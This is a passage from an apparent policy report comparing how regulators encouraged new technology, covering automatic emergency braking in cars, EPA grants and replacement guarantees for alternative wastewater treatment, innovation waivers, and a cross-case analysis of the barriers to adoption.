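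The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they estimated its exposure from crashes in which another driver hit it from behind. A car's own automatic braking does not prevent these crashes, but they happen more often to cars that spend more time in traffic. The study compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind.

In the raw figures, cars with pedestrian braking had about 14 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles for every 1,000 times another vehicle hit them from behind. That is roughly a quarter fewer than the 20 or so for cars without it. But newer cars tend to crash less anyway, and their drivers and roads may differ too. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the reduction was only 9 per cent, with a margin of error from 3 to 14 per cent.

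The method could overstate the system's benefit if cars with automatic braking stop suddenly more often and are therefore hit from behind more often. PARTS also could not tell whether drivers had switched the system off, which would make it look less effective than it is. Carmakers supplied the data and helped to direct the work, although MITRE, a non-profit organisation, did the analysis. Earlier IIHS research also found that the system roughly halves rear-end crashes, so the main result is probably sound. The same research found that a warning alone reduced these crashes by nearly a third, so automatic braking accounts for only part of the benefit.

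PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to look at injuries. Rear-end crashes that caused a moderate or worse injury fell by 55 per cent, but those that killed or seriously injured someone fell by only 42 per cent. The researchers suggest that the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle.

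Only about 1 per cent of the rear-end crashes in the study killed or seriously injured anyone. The system therefore prevents many crashes but relatively few deaths. Pedestrian crashes are much deadlier, and the system's benefit in those has so far been small.

### Why carmakers moved quickly

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so none of them needed NHTSA's permission to fit automatic emergency braking. The expected delay (D) and the chance of refusal (q) in the adoption formula were therefore close to zero. Unlike the first users of continuous manufacturing, the first company to fit the system didn't have to teach a regulator how to assess it.

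Automatic braking also makes a car safer even if no other car on the road has it, whereas electronic freight brakes work only when nearly every car in the train has them.

Safety ratings helped carmakers sell automatic braking, because a buyer cannot judge a braking system in a showroom but can compare stars or awards. In late 2015 NHTSA announced that it would include automatic braking in its five-star ratings from the 2018 model year, and the US transportation secretary said such technology "should be widely accessible", as quoted in MotorWeek's *20 Automakers Commit to make Automatic Emergency Braking Standard on New Vehicles*. IIHS gives its own awards, which carmakers like to advertise. Insurers gain from fewer crashes, so they had good reason to pay for the testing.

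The ratings seem to reflect how well automatic braking works on the road. PARTS found that it prevented fewer crashes in models that had failed the government's braking tests than in equipped models overall.

Ratings can also become stricter without a new law. By 2022 most carmakers' standard systems earned the top grade in the IIHS test, so it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) announced that the institute would drop the test from its award criteria and add a night-time pedestrian test, because most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark.

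The government has been slower to update its ratings. In 2024 NHTSA said it would add pedestrian braking and other features to the five-star programme and tighten the braking criteria from the 2026 model year. In September 2025 it delayed the changes by a year, after an industry group complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

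The shared promise probably also made it easier for each company to act. A carmaker that adds equipment to a cheap model risks losing buyers to a rival that leaves it out, but that risk was small with nearly the whole market signed up. The agreement also brought the system to buyers who never look at safety ratings. In 2017, by Consumer Reports' count, only 19 per cent of models had automatic emergency braking as standard, and the rest offered it as an extra or not at all.

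### Would it have happened anyway?

PARTS calls the agreement "instrumental" in the rapid spread of automatic braking. Its members are the carmakers and the agency that made the agreement, so its judgment is not impartial.

Features outside the agreement are a better test of its effect. Pedestrian braking and lane keeping spread almost as fast as automatic emergency braking, even though no carmaker had promised to fit them. That suggests much of the rise in automatic emergency braking would have happened without the agreement. But these features often use the same forward-facing camera, so if the agreement led companies to put a camera in every car, it also made the other features cheaper to add. IIHS had also made pedestrian braking a condition for its awards, so ratings may have helped it spread.

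Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a more revealing comparison. It usually relies on the same sensors as automatic braking, and the two spread together until 2018. Automatic braking then pulled ahead, and by 2023 it was in 94 per cent of new cars, compared with 68 per cent for adaptive cruise control. Carmakers made the braking standard but still sold the cruise control as an extra on many models. The agreement and the ratings together may therefore explain much of the gap, though carmakers might have treated a safety feature differently from a convenience anyway.

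The slowest manufacturers provide the best evidence that the agreement itself had an effect. General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover each raised the share of their vehicles with automatic emergency braking by about 25 percentage points in the final year, and Maserati had made no progress the year before. If General Motors built about as many vehicles as in 2017, its final-year rise alone put the system into some 700,000 more of them. Public criticism may have helped too. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (December 2020), a Consumer Reports official singled out Fiat Chrysler as lagging far behind. Fiat Chrysler's share rose from 14 per cent to 96 per cent in two years.

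The late rush may have had other causes. Supply problems may have held some companies back in 2022, as they did Honda, and carmakers knew a legal requirement was coming because Congress had ordered a rule in 2021. But that rule was still years from taking effect, and the four companies caught up exactly when the agreement's deadline fell.

The evidence from heavier trucks, which had a later deadline, supports the same conclusion. In 2023 General Motors had the system on 98 per cent of its light vehicles but only 6 per cent of those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. Engineering may explain some of this gap, since PARTS found that the system prevents fewer crashes in heavier vehicles. The target for 2025 was also easier than the 2016 announcement had suggested, because it applied to each company's whole production rather than to the heavier trucks separately, and General Motors already met it.

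The agreement probably led the slowest companies to adopt automatic emergency braking a few years sooner, but it had little effect on early adopters. That was a useful result for a measure that cost the public very little.

Another complaint is that the agreement's standard was too low, since it did not require systems to detect pedestrians or work at highway speeds. Consumer Reports asked for both when the first progress report came out, and again in 2020. Supporters can reply that an easy standard was needed to get every company to sign, and that a modest reduction in speed still matters. A car that hits at 15 miles an hour instead of 25 has 64 per cent less kinetic energy. The low standard also didn't hold systems back, since most were well above it by 2022. But the agreement gave companies no reason to exceed it, so any incentive had to come from ratings and competition.

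### The 2024 rule

The 2021 infrastructure law required the Department of Transportation to mandate automatic braking on new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's 2023 proposal was much stricter than the voluntary agreement. A car passed under the agreement if it slowed by 10 miles an hour in a test at 25, but the proposal would require it to avoid hitting the vehicle in front at up to 50 miles an hour and to stop for pedestrians from up to 40, including in the dark.

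The final rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, followed in 2024 and covers nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the system must start braking for an imminent crash with a vehicle at speeds of up to 90 miles an hour, and with a pedestrian at up to 45. The system must also avoid contact in a series of tests at increasing speeds. Large manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

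CBT News' *NHTSA finalizes life-saving automatic emergency braking rule* reports that NHTSA expected the rule to save 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, and that its deputy administrator said the technology was "now mature enough to require it in all new cars and light trucks". The 360 lives are equivalent to just under 1 per cent of the 39,254 deaths in American motor vehicle crashes in 2024.

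Opponents of the rule first petitioned the agency, which in November 2024 clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test but refused the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The industry also challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing to amend the rule, and the case remained on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

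On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposed amendment that would move the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. Early tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for evidence on whether the tests are practicable and on the danger of cars braking for no reason.

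Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and police organisations, pointed out that carmakers had been given more than five years and that about 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a system that satisfied the 2016 agreement may fall far short of the 2024 test requirements.

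The agency's technical argument is plausible, since braking from high speed has to start earlier, when a crash is less certain. But if the 2024 forecast is right and no carmaker meets the standard early, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 extra deaths over the life of the cars sold without the better systems. NHTSA could reduce that number by keeping the 2029 date for the tests at lower speeds and in daylight, and postponing only the tests that current cars fail.

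The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment. September 2029 remains the legal deadline unless NHTSA makes the change final, so carmakers have to design their 2030 models without knowing which date will apply.

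## Wastewater plants: grants that covered the risk of failure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encouraged towns to try new ways of treating sewage by paying more of the building cost than usual and offering to pay again if the new plant failed. None of the other regulators in these cases offered as much; carmakers, for example, paid for automatic braking themselves. Towns took on nearly 2,700 projects with the EPA's help between 1979 and 1987. But when auditors asked the people responsible for 70 of the more experimental projects why they had chosen them, most said the money had not affected their choice.

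### Why a town engineer plays safe

An ordinary treatment plant exposes sewage to bacteria that consume most of the pollutants, then lets the solids settle in large tanks. The Clean Water Act of 1972 required towns to treat their sewage to national standards and offered them up to 75 per cent of the cost of building a plant. Towns could choose how to meet the standards.

Cheaper methods existed, especially for small communities. Kenbridge, Virginia, had land next to its plant that suited "overland flow", in which sewage trickles down a grassy slope while plants and soil bacteria clean it. GAO's *Information on the Use of Alternative Wastewater Treatment Systems* (1994) puts the cost at $88,000 a year, compared with $168,800 for a lagoon with mechanical aerators.

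Most towns leave the choice of plant design to a consulting engineer, who has little to gain from trying a new one. An unfamiliar design takes more hours and more senior staff, and the town seldom pays extra for them. The engineer may be sued and lose future clients if the plant fails, and may earn less even if it works, because fees usually depend on the building cost. By GAO's figures, the fee would be about $75,000 for a $1 million plant and $320,000 for a $5 million one, so an engineer who saves a town $4 million would earn about $245,000 less.

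Town officials also had reason to be careful, because a failed plant is expensive and politically embarrassing and can leave the town in breach of its discharge limits. Deadlines in the Act made them more cautious. EPA's national coordinator for new technology told auditors that when towns had to solve a difficult problem quickly, they generally chose solutions they knew would work.

### The 1977 offer

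Congress amended the Act in 1977 to favour "alternative" and "innovative" technologies. EPA's *Report to Congress on Alternative Decentralized and Centralized Wastewater Treatment Technology* (2021) defines alternative technologies as proven methods that reuse wastewater or its contents, recover energy or avoid discharging pollutants. They include on-site treatment and cheaper sewers for small communities. Innovative technologies are promising methods that engineers have not fully proven in the conditions where a town plans to use them.

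For both groups, the federal share of building costs rose from 75 to 85 per cent. From 1985 the ordinary share fell to 55 per cent and the higher one to 75, which doubled the gap to 20 points. A project could still qualify if its lifetime cost was up to 15 per cent above the cheapest option's, according to the rules on the legal website FindLaw. Each state had to reserve at least half a per cent of its grant money for innovative projects, and lost whatever it had not committed within two years.

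If a new plant did not perform as designed, EPA could pay up to the full cost of modifying or replacing it. The rules used the word "may", so EPA was not required to pay.

Cedar Rocks, West Virginia, is an example of what the offer was worth. In 1978 the lowest bid for an ordinary gravity sewer, which needs large pipes in deep trenches, was $2.15 million. The town then built a vacuum sewer, which sucks waste through smaller, shallower pipes, for $1.23 million. The table applies the programme's standard shares to those prices. It assumes that, without the guarantee, a town whose vacuum sewer failed would have to buy the gravity sewer with its own money.

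| | Gravity sewer, 75% grant | Vacuum sewer, 75% grant | Vacuum sewer, 85% grant and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $2,150,000 | $1,230,000 | $1,230,000 |
| Federal grant | $1,612,500 | $922,500 | $1,045,500 |
| Town pays if the sewer works | $537,500 | $307,500 | $184,500 |
| Town pays if it fails and needs replacing | – | $2,457,500 | $184,500 |

Without the programme, the vacuum sewer saves $920,000, but the town gets only $230,000 of that because the federal government pays three quarters of the cost and so gets three quarters of the saving. A failure costs the town more than $2 million. A town that looked only at the average cost would therefore reject the vacuum sewer if it thought the chance of failure was above about 11 per cent. The larger grant raises that limit to about 16 per cent. The guarantee removes the financial risk entirely, so on paper it was much more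 valuable than the larger grant.

### What towns built

Between 1979 and 1987, EPA put about $3.3 billion into nearly 2,100 alternative projects and $1 billion into almost 600 innovative ones. Most of that money was the ordinary grant, so the encouragement itself cost much less. Up to June 1983, innovative projects received $595 million, of which only $70 million was the bonus.

About half of the alternative projects were in communities of fewer than 3,000 people. The most common were cheaper kinds of sewer (415 projects), spreading treated sludge on land (366) and irrigating land with wastewater (294).

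The two groups together made up about 40 per cent of the roughly 6,750 projects EPA funded in those years. *Dealing with innovative and alternative technology*, an article in a water engineers' journal, gives a figure of only about 10 per cent under the 1972 Act, which encouraged new methods but paid no bonus for them. Some of the increase was probably a real change in what was built, but after 1977 the label brought money, so towns and states also had a new reason to apply it to plants they would have built anyway.

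Failures are much less well documented. Neither EPA's 2021 report nor GAO's audits count the plants that failed or the replacements EPA paid for. In 1994 GAO wrote only that a number of systems had fallen short of expectations. One device, the rotating biological contactor, evidently caused enough trouble to need its own rule. It is a set of discs that turn through sewage while bacteria growing on them feed on the pollutants. According to the text of the rule published by the compliance firm J. J. Keller, EPA could pay the whole cost of replacing failed contactors if the town showed that nobody, including its engineers and suppliers, had been negligent. That condition discouraged carelessness, but it also put the burden of proof on the town.

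Without a count of failures, nobody can say what the insurance cost or whether towns took sensible risks.

### What the auditors concluded

EPA and its auditors judged the programme differently. In 1989 EPA told Congress that the programme had been "tremendously successful", and that it had moved land treatment, sludge spreading, cheaper sewers and on-site systems from relative obscurity towards wider acceptance. These are largely the methods that EPA funded most often, as one would expect if the grants had helped them spread.

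GAO's *EPA's Innovative Technology Program for Waste Water Treatment Needs Better Controls* (1984) found that the program had only limited success. It covered the smaller, riskier group, reviewing 70 of the 175 innovative projects approved up to April 1982. Relying mainly on EPA's technical experts in Cincinnati, it judged 32 truly innovative and 24 doubtful. The files on the other 14 had too little information to judge. The doubtful projects had received $20.2 million in bonuses.

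Virginia, for example, received bonuses for oxidation ditches, which treat sewage in a loop-shaped channel, because the state had never used them. In 1975 there were already 558 such plants in 40 states. Tulsa received a bonus for a heat-recovery system of a type in use since the 1930s.

EPA answered that the programme was also meant to overcome institutional risk, such as a state agency's reluctance to approve the first plant of its kind. This argument has some merit, because engineers can still fear an unfamiliar design after it has worked elsewhere, and spreading a good method can do as much for clean rivers as inventing one. But if a type of plant is already common in 40 other states, visiting one nearby would probably help a nervous state more than a bonus would. States also had a reason to apply the label generously, because they had to spend the reserved money by a deadline.

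Staffing also affected how many projects were innovative. In the Dallas region, 22 of 23 were. The coordinator there spent about three quarters of his time on the programme and sent nearly every proposal to the Cincinnati experts. His counterpart in Philadelphia, where only 5 of 24 projects clearly qualified as innovative, could spare only 5 to 10 per cent of his time for it. EPA later tightened its procedures and reported that all 48 innovative projects of 1985 met the test, although it was checking its own regions' work.

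GAO asked why towns had chosen the new methods. For 53 of the 70 projects, engineers and officials said the incentives had not affected the choice, and usually pointed to cost or ease of operation instead. West Monroe, Louisiana, expected to save $3.3 million on construction by improving its existing lagoons. The bonus was a stated reason for only 13 projects. Nine of those were in the Dallas region, including six in towns of fewer than 1,500 people.

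These answers probably understate the effect a little, since engineers like to say they chose on merit. GAO also spoke only to people whose projects had gone ahead. Even so, much of the bonus money seems to have gone to towns that did not need persuading.

### A guarantee that states did not want to honour

Only three or four of the 70 projects cited the replacement guarantee, although it should have been worth far more than the bonus to a town worried about failure. The main reason was that the money for replacements came out of the state's ordinary grant allotment. Replacing one town's plant would make another town wait longer for its first, and five of the 11 states GAO visited were reluctant or unwilling to do that. Some mentioned the guarantee only if a town asked. Illinois told towns that a replacement request would have to wait in line with all other grant requests.

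Montrose, Colorado, had chosen a process that would burn most of its sludge under high pressure in a well 6,000 feet deep. The well would have been expensive to drill but cheap to run. When the state said that replacement money might not be available, the city switched to a conventional plant. The guarantee of replacement money could matter a great deal when a method was truly risky, but only if a town believed the money would be there.

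The guarantee of a free replacement protected the town's budget but not the reputation of the consulting engineer, who usually chose the technology. Some states also added obstacles. Louisiana, for example, limited overland flow to 4 inches of wastewater a week when EPA recommended 6 to 16, so towns needed more land and saved less.

GAO proposed that EPA choose promising technologies itself, pay up to the full cost of trying them in willing towns, and publish the results. Engineers would risk less by working on an official experiment. A pilot plant in Salt Lake City had already shown the value of such trials. Its new type of filter clogged with dust and its air holes were too small, and these faults would have cost much more to fix in a full-sized plant. EPA liked the idea but would not take the money from the construction grants. GAO reported that EPA later declined to ask for new money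 because the grants were ending and more spending on wastewater did not fit the administration's policy.

### Innovation waivers: more time but no money

In 1977 Congress also created innovation waivers under the air and water laws, which gave firms that tried a new way of cutting pollution extra time to comply without penalty. Under the Clean Air Act, a new factory could get up to seven years, and up to three more to install ordinary equipment if the new technology failed. An existing factory could get five years, with no extra time after a failure.

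Hardly anyone used them. By January 1980, EPA had received five applications for new factories and about 18 for existing ones, and had approved one, according to a survey for the Department of Commerce cited in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985).

Part of the trouble was that a firm seeking a waiver for a new factory had to show both that its technology was not yet "adequately demonstrated" and that it "will operate effectively". EPA published no guidance on where the line between the two lay. The agency had also put its enforcement office in charge of the waivers, and the staff there feared that many firms would apply to buy time. They read the law narrowly, did little to publicise the waivers and took a long time over the few applications they received. Ashford and colleagues add that firms had other ways to delay, such as the Clean Air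 Act's ordinary extensions, and that the time limits were too short for a radical invention.

The Pennsylvania Electric Company applied in November 1977 to clean its coal before burning it at its Homer City power station, instead of fitting the usual scrubbers to the chimney. EPA took several years to decide that the method was innovative. The system cut sulphur dioxide from more than 3 pounds per million British thermal units of heat to 1.4, but the limit was 1.2. EPA did not fine the company, because it had made an honest effort and its method promised lower costs and less waste. Ashford and colleagues call this approach "fail-soft" and recommend it, with close monitoring to prevent abuse.

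The water law's waiver had a clearer test but gave firms even less time. EPA issued its final rule in June 1984, nearly seven years after the law passed, and no waiver could run past July 1987. Even a firm that applied immediately had only three years to build and perfect something new.

A waiver protected a firm from fines while it experimented, but if the experiment failed, the firm still had to buy the conventional equipment. Town engineers had the opposite problem, with money for a second plant if the first failed but no relief from their deadlines. A 1984 law on hazardous waste created a one-year permit for experiments, renewable three times, which was closer to what is now called a sandbox. EPA helped set the terms from the start, so a firm could learn of objections before it had spent much.

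Ashford and colleagues argue that the strictness of the standard does more than waivers or anything else to bring about new technology. When the workplace safety agency set a tough limit on lead in 1978 and gave the main smelters ten years to meet it through engineering, the industry developed a way to turn ore into metal in a single step. In response to a looser limit on asbestos, manufacturers mostly installed hoods and vacuum systems and did little to look for substitutes.

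The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but weaker about its size, because it rests on case studies with no comparison industries and some of the innovations were already under way. The paper also warns that firms may stop trying if they expect most of the industry to miss a deadline, since the deadline will then probably move. This later happened with train control.

### After the grants

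Congress ended the programme after 1990 and replaced construction grants with state funds that lend to towns. The loan terms were the same for new and conventional methods and included no replacement guarantee.

Judging by the Cedar Rocks figures, loans should have helped the cheaper methods. A town that repays the whole cost also keeps the whole saving, so the vacuum sewer would cost less on average unless its chance of failure was above 43 per cent. But small towns cannot rely on averages, because a town whose vacuum sewer failed would owe almost $3.4 million for two sewers.

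The summary of GAO's *Alternative Strategies Needed to Reduce Wastewater Treatment Costs* (1992) describes the new methods as "used sparingly". Two years later GAO reported that the main barrier was a lack of knowledge among engineers and officials. EPA had cut its spending on wastewater engineering research from about $19 million in 1979 to $880,000 in 1993, and most of its technical manuals were out of date. In Gloucester, Massachusetts, an engineering firm estimated that alternative systems would cost $13.6 million and ordinary sewers $25.2 million. City and state officials said the rock and high water table ruled out most on-site treatment. Neither side had the data to settle whether this was true, and the city agreed to test four systems.

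Interest in alternative technologies fell but did not disappear. Wisconsin and Massachusetts began rewriting codes that had assumed conventional plants, and makers of sewer pumps fixed the corrosion in early models. The size of the decline is hard to measure because EPA has little data on the use of alternative technologies. Of the $145.4 billion in assistance that the state funds provided from 1988, about $504 million, or 0.3 per cent, went to septic tanks and other decentralised systems. But decentralised systems were only one of the groups of technologies that the old programme had supported, and the cheapest.

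The grants therefore paid for many plants, mostly in small towns that could not easily have afforded conventional ones, but they did much less to change what engineers would recommend once the money stopped. Published results might have done more, since a cautious engineer can cite them to a client long after a grant has ended. In 1994, after spending $4.4 billion on the projects, EPA was still considering whether to spend $650,000 to publish the evaluations it already had and find out how the other projects were performing.

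## Why uptake was slow in some cases and fast in others

Automatic emergency braking is the only one of the seven technologies that reached wide use within ten years of the first official encouragement, and the only one that reached wide use without a law requiring it. In the table, wide use means that more than half of the units that could have the technology, such as new cars, drugs or railway miles, do have it.

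| Case | Main tools | Years from first encouragement to wide use | Who paid | Who benefited | Prior approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous drug manufacturing | Guidance, early meetings, special legal status | Not reached after 24 | Drug company | Patients and hospitals, the company a little | Yes, for each drug | 17 approvals by May 2026 |
| Digital reactor protection | Clearer guidance, earlier decisions | Not reached after almost 20 | Plant owner | People near the plant, the owner a little | Yes, for each plant | Few applications |
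| Electronic freight brakes | Inspection relief | Not reached after 20 | Car owners and railroads | Railroads and people near the track | No, a 2008 rule gave permission in advance | About a dozen trains, none by 2024 |
| Train control | Money for prototypes, a performance standard, then a mandate | About 23, nine of them under the mandate | Railroads | Passengers, crews and people near the track | Yes, for each railroad's system | About 7 per cent of required miles in service or development before the mandate, all by 2020 |
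| Artificial intelligence against money laundering | Promise of leniency for trials | Not reached after 8 | Bank | The public, the bank a little | No, but examiners check later | 18 per cent of specialists reported full use in 2025 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Published voluntary agreement, safety ratings | About 4 | Carmaker and buyer | Drivers, other road users and insurers | No | 94 per cent of new cars by 2023 |
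| New wastewater methods | Larger grants, replacement guarantee | Not reached in 13 | Mostly the federal government | Towns, river users and the federal government | Yes, usually from the state | About 40 per cent of funded projects from 1979 to 1987 |

The dates involve some judgement. For freight brakes the count starts in August 2006, when the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) announced that it would change its rules to encourage investment and asked railroads to send in plans before the new rules were ready. Counting from 1997, when the FRA first helped to write technical standards, would give 29 years. Banks have had only eight years, which is not long for a new method in a regulated industry. Uptake was slow for the brakes and fast for the cars under any reasonable choice of dates.

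Each of the usual explanations for slow uptake fits some of these cases but not others, which does not make any of them wrong. In the adoption formula, any one of the cost of switching, the cost of delay and the risk of refusal can be enough to stop a firm from adopting a technology, so a technology spreads unaided only when all three are small.

### Regulatory uncertainty

None of the four technologies that needed case-by-case approval reached wide use voluntarily. The nuclear plants are the best evidence that needing approval slowed uptake, because the same owners largely converted the control systems they could change without permission but replaced hardly any protection systems. Freight brakes are the clearest evidence that uncertainty about approval was not the only obstacle. The FRA had published its technical requirements and given permission in advance, so the railroads knew what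 it would accept, but most of them still kept their old brakes.

Braeutigam's older paper, *The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation*, separates three things a regulated firm doesn't know when it considers an innovation: whether and when the technology will work, how long the regulator will delay it, and how much the firm will benefit once it has permission. Guidance and early meetings help mainly with the regulator's delay. The railroads' doubts were about reliability and savings, which guidance would not have settled.

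Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue in their commentary on recent studies, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, that the evidence on regulation itself is mixed but that uncertainty about the rules consistently discourages investment, especially by small firms. Stern's study of medical devices, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, similarly found that small firms were less likely to be the first to enter a new device market.

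When firms cite regulatory uncertainty, that is good evidence that it deters them, but weaker evidence that it is the main deterrent. It is a convenient reason for a firm to give, because it puts the responsibility on somebody else. In drug manufacturing, more than a decade of approvals within the FDA's deadlines should have made companies more confident, yet the number of approvals a year has not risen.

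### Weak private benefit

Weak private benefit fits more of the seven cases than any other explanation. Train control is the strongest example of a technology that did not pay, since by the FRA's own figures its safety benefits were worth far less than it cost. In the drug, nuclear and banking cases, too, the firm buys the equipment but most of the extra safety goes to other people.

Wastewater is harder to explain, because the new methods could save a town a lot of money. However, the consulting engineer who chose the method did not receive those savings.

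Benefits can also come from an unexpected source. *Paying for Progress* (El Amrani and Evdokimova, 2026) studies how American hospitals adopted a procedure that replaces a heart valve through a tube, usually passed along an artery from the leg, instead of by open-heart surgery. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, covered the procedure from its 2012 financial year. For three years it paid hospitals roughly the same as for surgery, although the new valve made the procedure more expensive. Hospitals therefore earned less from each procedure than from surgery, which gave them a reason to wait for a better price.

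Of the hospitals that adopted, more than two fifths did so in those three years. Patients travelled further to reach a hospital that offered the procedure, and many of them had ordinary surgery there. Of the patients who bypassed a nearer hospital without the procedure during this period, 68 per cent ended up having surgery. In the researchers' model, the patients a programme attracts account for nine tenths of the value of adopting, and half of the early adopters would not have adopted without them.

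The estimated size of that effect depends on a model in which hospitals predict future payments perfectly. Hospitals might also have started early to gain experience. El Amrani and Evdokimova think this alone cannot explain the early start, because experience shortens hospital stays but does not make the valve cheaper, and hospitals with no local rival started no earlier than others.

Safety ratings helped carmakers with good braking systems win customers. In most of the other cases, the customer can't see the technology. A patient doesn't know whether a factory made her tablets in batches or on a continuous line, and few people choose a bank for its money-laundering software. A regulator could publish such information, but that would probably do less to speed uptake for tablets than for heart valves, since people care much more about how a surgeon will open their chest than about how their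 tablets are made.

### Network effects

Freight brakes are a clear example of slow uptake, because a car with only electronic brakes can't brake in an ordinary train. A Federal Railroad Administration research project treated the sharing of cars among railroads as a technical barrier and worked on one solution, an "emulator" that lets a car with electronic brakes work in a conventional train. Researchers adapted three sets of the equipment to the industry's standard and tested them with locomotives and cars from other suppliers. The emulator may help, but testing three sets is far from converting the fleet.

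American railroads gave up the new brakes even on coal trains, which largely avoid the problem because the same cars stay together. Banks are more direct evidence against the explanation. A bank can install a machine-learning model whether or not its rivals do, but most have not put one into full use.

Regulatory review also creates a less obvious network effect. Reviewers learn from each application, so the value of applying depends partly on how many others have already applied, much as the value of an electronic brake depends on whether the other cars in the train have one. This gave applicants a reason to let others go first, which carmakers didn't have because they certify their own vehicles.

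### Fear of what a tool reveals

Only the banks face this problem in its full form, and the hedged promise of leniency in 2018 did not remove it.

The FDA gave drug manufacturers a firmer assurance about data from sensor trials, but few had adopted the sensors four years later. Easing the fear of disclosure was therefore not enough for wide uptake. In the trade survey, more people named time and staff as obstacles than said they expected extra regulatory risk.

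Liability may affect technology that prevents harm differently from technology that detects it. Rogers's study of medical devices suggests that the threat of lawsuits can make firms more careful. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah (2025) report in *Regulation and Innovation*, a review of research commissioned by the British innovation agency Innovate UK, that strict liability may put firms off radical innovations, while moderate liability can help such innovations by giving customers confidence. But a firm that pays only when somebody discovers the harm has a reason to avoid looking for it. More liability could therefore encourage firms to adopt better brakes while discouraging them from adopting better detectors.

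### Well-founded doubt

Sometimes firms decline a technology because it isn't good enough. The freight railroads are the best example, since they had used the brakes in service before giving them up. When GAO asked outside experts about the department's forecasts of business savings, seven of the ten who commented said the forecasts relied on experience that might not be typical.

Doubts about the product do not explain the slow uptake in the drug case well, since nobody in the debate argues that the tablets are worse. The reactor controls are an intermediate case. The fear of a shared software fault was reasonable, but the regulator worried about it more than the owners did.

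It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm has good reasons to delay adopting a technology or is waiting for others to pay for the early mistakes, because in either case the firm will say the technology is unproven. Test data can help show which is true, but the Federal Railroad Administration did not get the reports it had required from the railroads.

### What each tool changes

The tools affect different terms in the formula B − C − D × R − q × L. The next table again uses the invented firm from the start, which expects a $60 million benefit, a $30 million switching cost, two extra months of review at $20 million a month, and no risk of refusal.

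| Tool | Closest case | What it changes | Result for the firm, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 − 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Early meetings | Drug factories | Extra review (D) falls to one month | 60 − 30 − 20 = +10 |
| Grant for half the cost | Wastewater | Switching cost (C) falls to 15 | 60 − 15 − 40 = +5 |
| Safety ratings | Cars | Benefit (B) rises to 75 as buyers respond | 75 − 30 − 40 = +5 |
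| Modest relief from inspections | Freight brakes | Benefit (B) rises to 65 | 65 − 30 − 40 = −5 |
| Promise of leniency | Banks | Loss (L) falls, but this firm expected no refusal | −10 |
| Deadline with a penalty of 50 | Train control | Keeping the old method now costs 50 | −10, against −50 for refusing |

A regulatory tool works if it does enough to reduce whatever is holding the firm back. The FRA's 2005 performance standard for train control made approval easier, but the obstacle was the price of the equipment. A promise of leniency has no effect on a firm that never expected penalties, though it could be enough to persuade one that did.

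The formula also leaves out the risk that an approved technology fails. A town engineer would want to subtract the chance of failure times the cost of replacing the plant. EPA's replacement guarantee was meant to address this risk, but it did little because some states were unwilling to pay.

A deadline forces firms to switch only if they believe the government will enforce it. If the firm in the table sees a one in ten chance of having to pay the $50 million penalty, refusing costs it $5 million on average and switching costs it $10 million, so it refuses. When railroads were collectively late in building train control in 2015, Congress extended the deadline. They eventually built it because Congress kept the requirement.

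Grants have a different weakness, which is that much of the money goes to firms that would have adopted anyway. El Amrani and Evdokimova quantify this for the heart-valve procedure. When Medicare raised the payment in its 2015 financial year, hospitals that had offered the procedure since 2012 used it about 10 per cent more, but the number of hospitals starting to offer it did not jump. They estimate that raising the payment two years earlier would have added about one hospital for $95 million, because Medicare would have paid the higher rate on every case at every hospital. A lump sum to hospitals that their model predicted would not adopt the procedure would have added 24 to 54, at $7 million to $10 million each. Vouchers to help patients travel would have added 40 at about $5 million each.

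These results come from simulations, and a real agency would need to predict which hospitals are reluctant nearly as well as the model does. Firms that heard about such a scheme would also have a reason to look reluctant. But the finding agrees with evidence from the wastewater programme, where most engineers and officials told GAO that the incentives had made no difference. Both suggest paying for first attempts by firms that would otherwise hold back.

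### Why encouragement by a gatekeeper is weak

An agency that approves products one at a time can promise a firm its attention but not its approval, because that would mean deciding before it had seen the evidence. FDA officials told GAO that their early-meeting programme aimed to keep new technology from delaying the review once an application arrived. That aim is sensible, and it concerns D for companies that have already decided to apply. It does not change q, which is what worries a company with a valuable drug at stake.

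Companies also pay the cost again for each product. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of device makers, mostly young companies, that put the average cost of getting a device through the FDA at $24 million for moderate-risk devices and $75 million for high-risk ones. Companies may exaggerate such figures, and some of that spending would be sensible without a regulator. Still, a firm will have to spend much of this money even after meeting the agency's staff, reading its guidance and hearing its leaders praise the technology.

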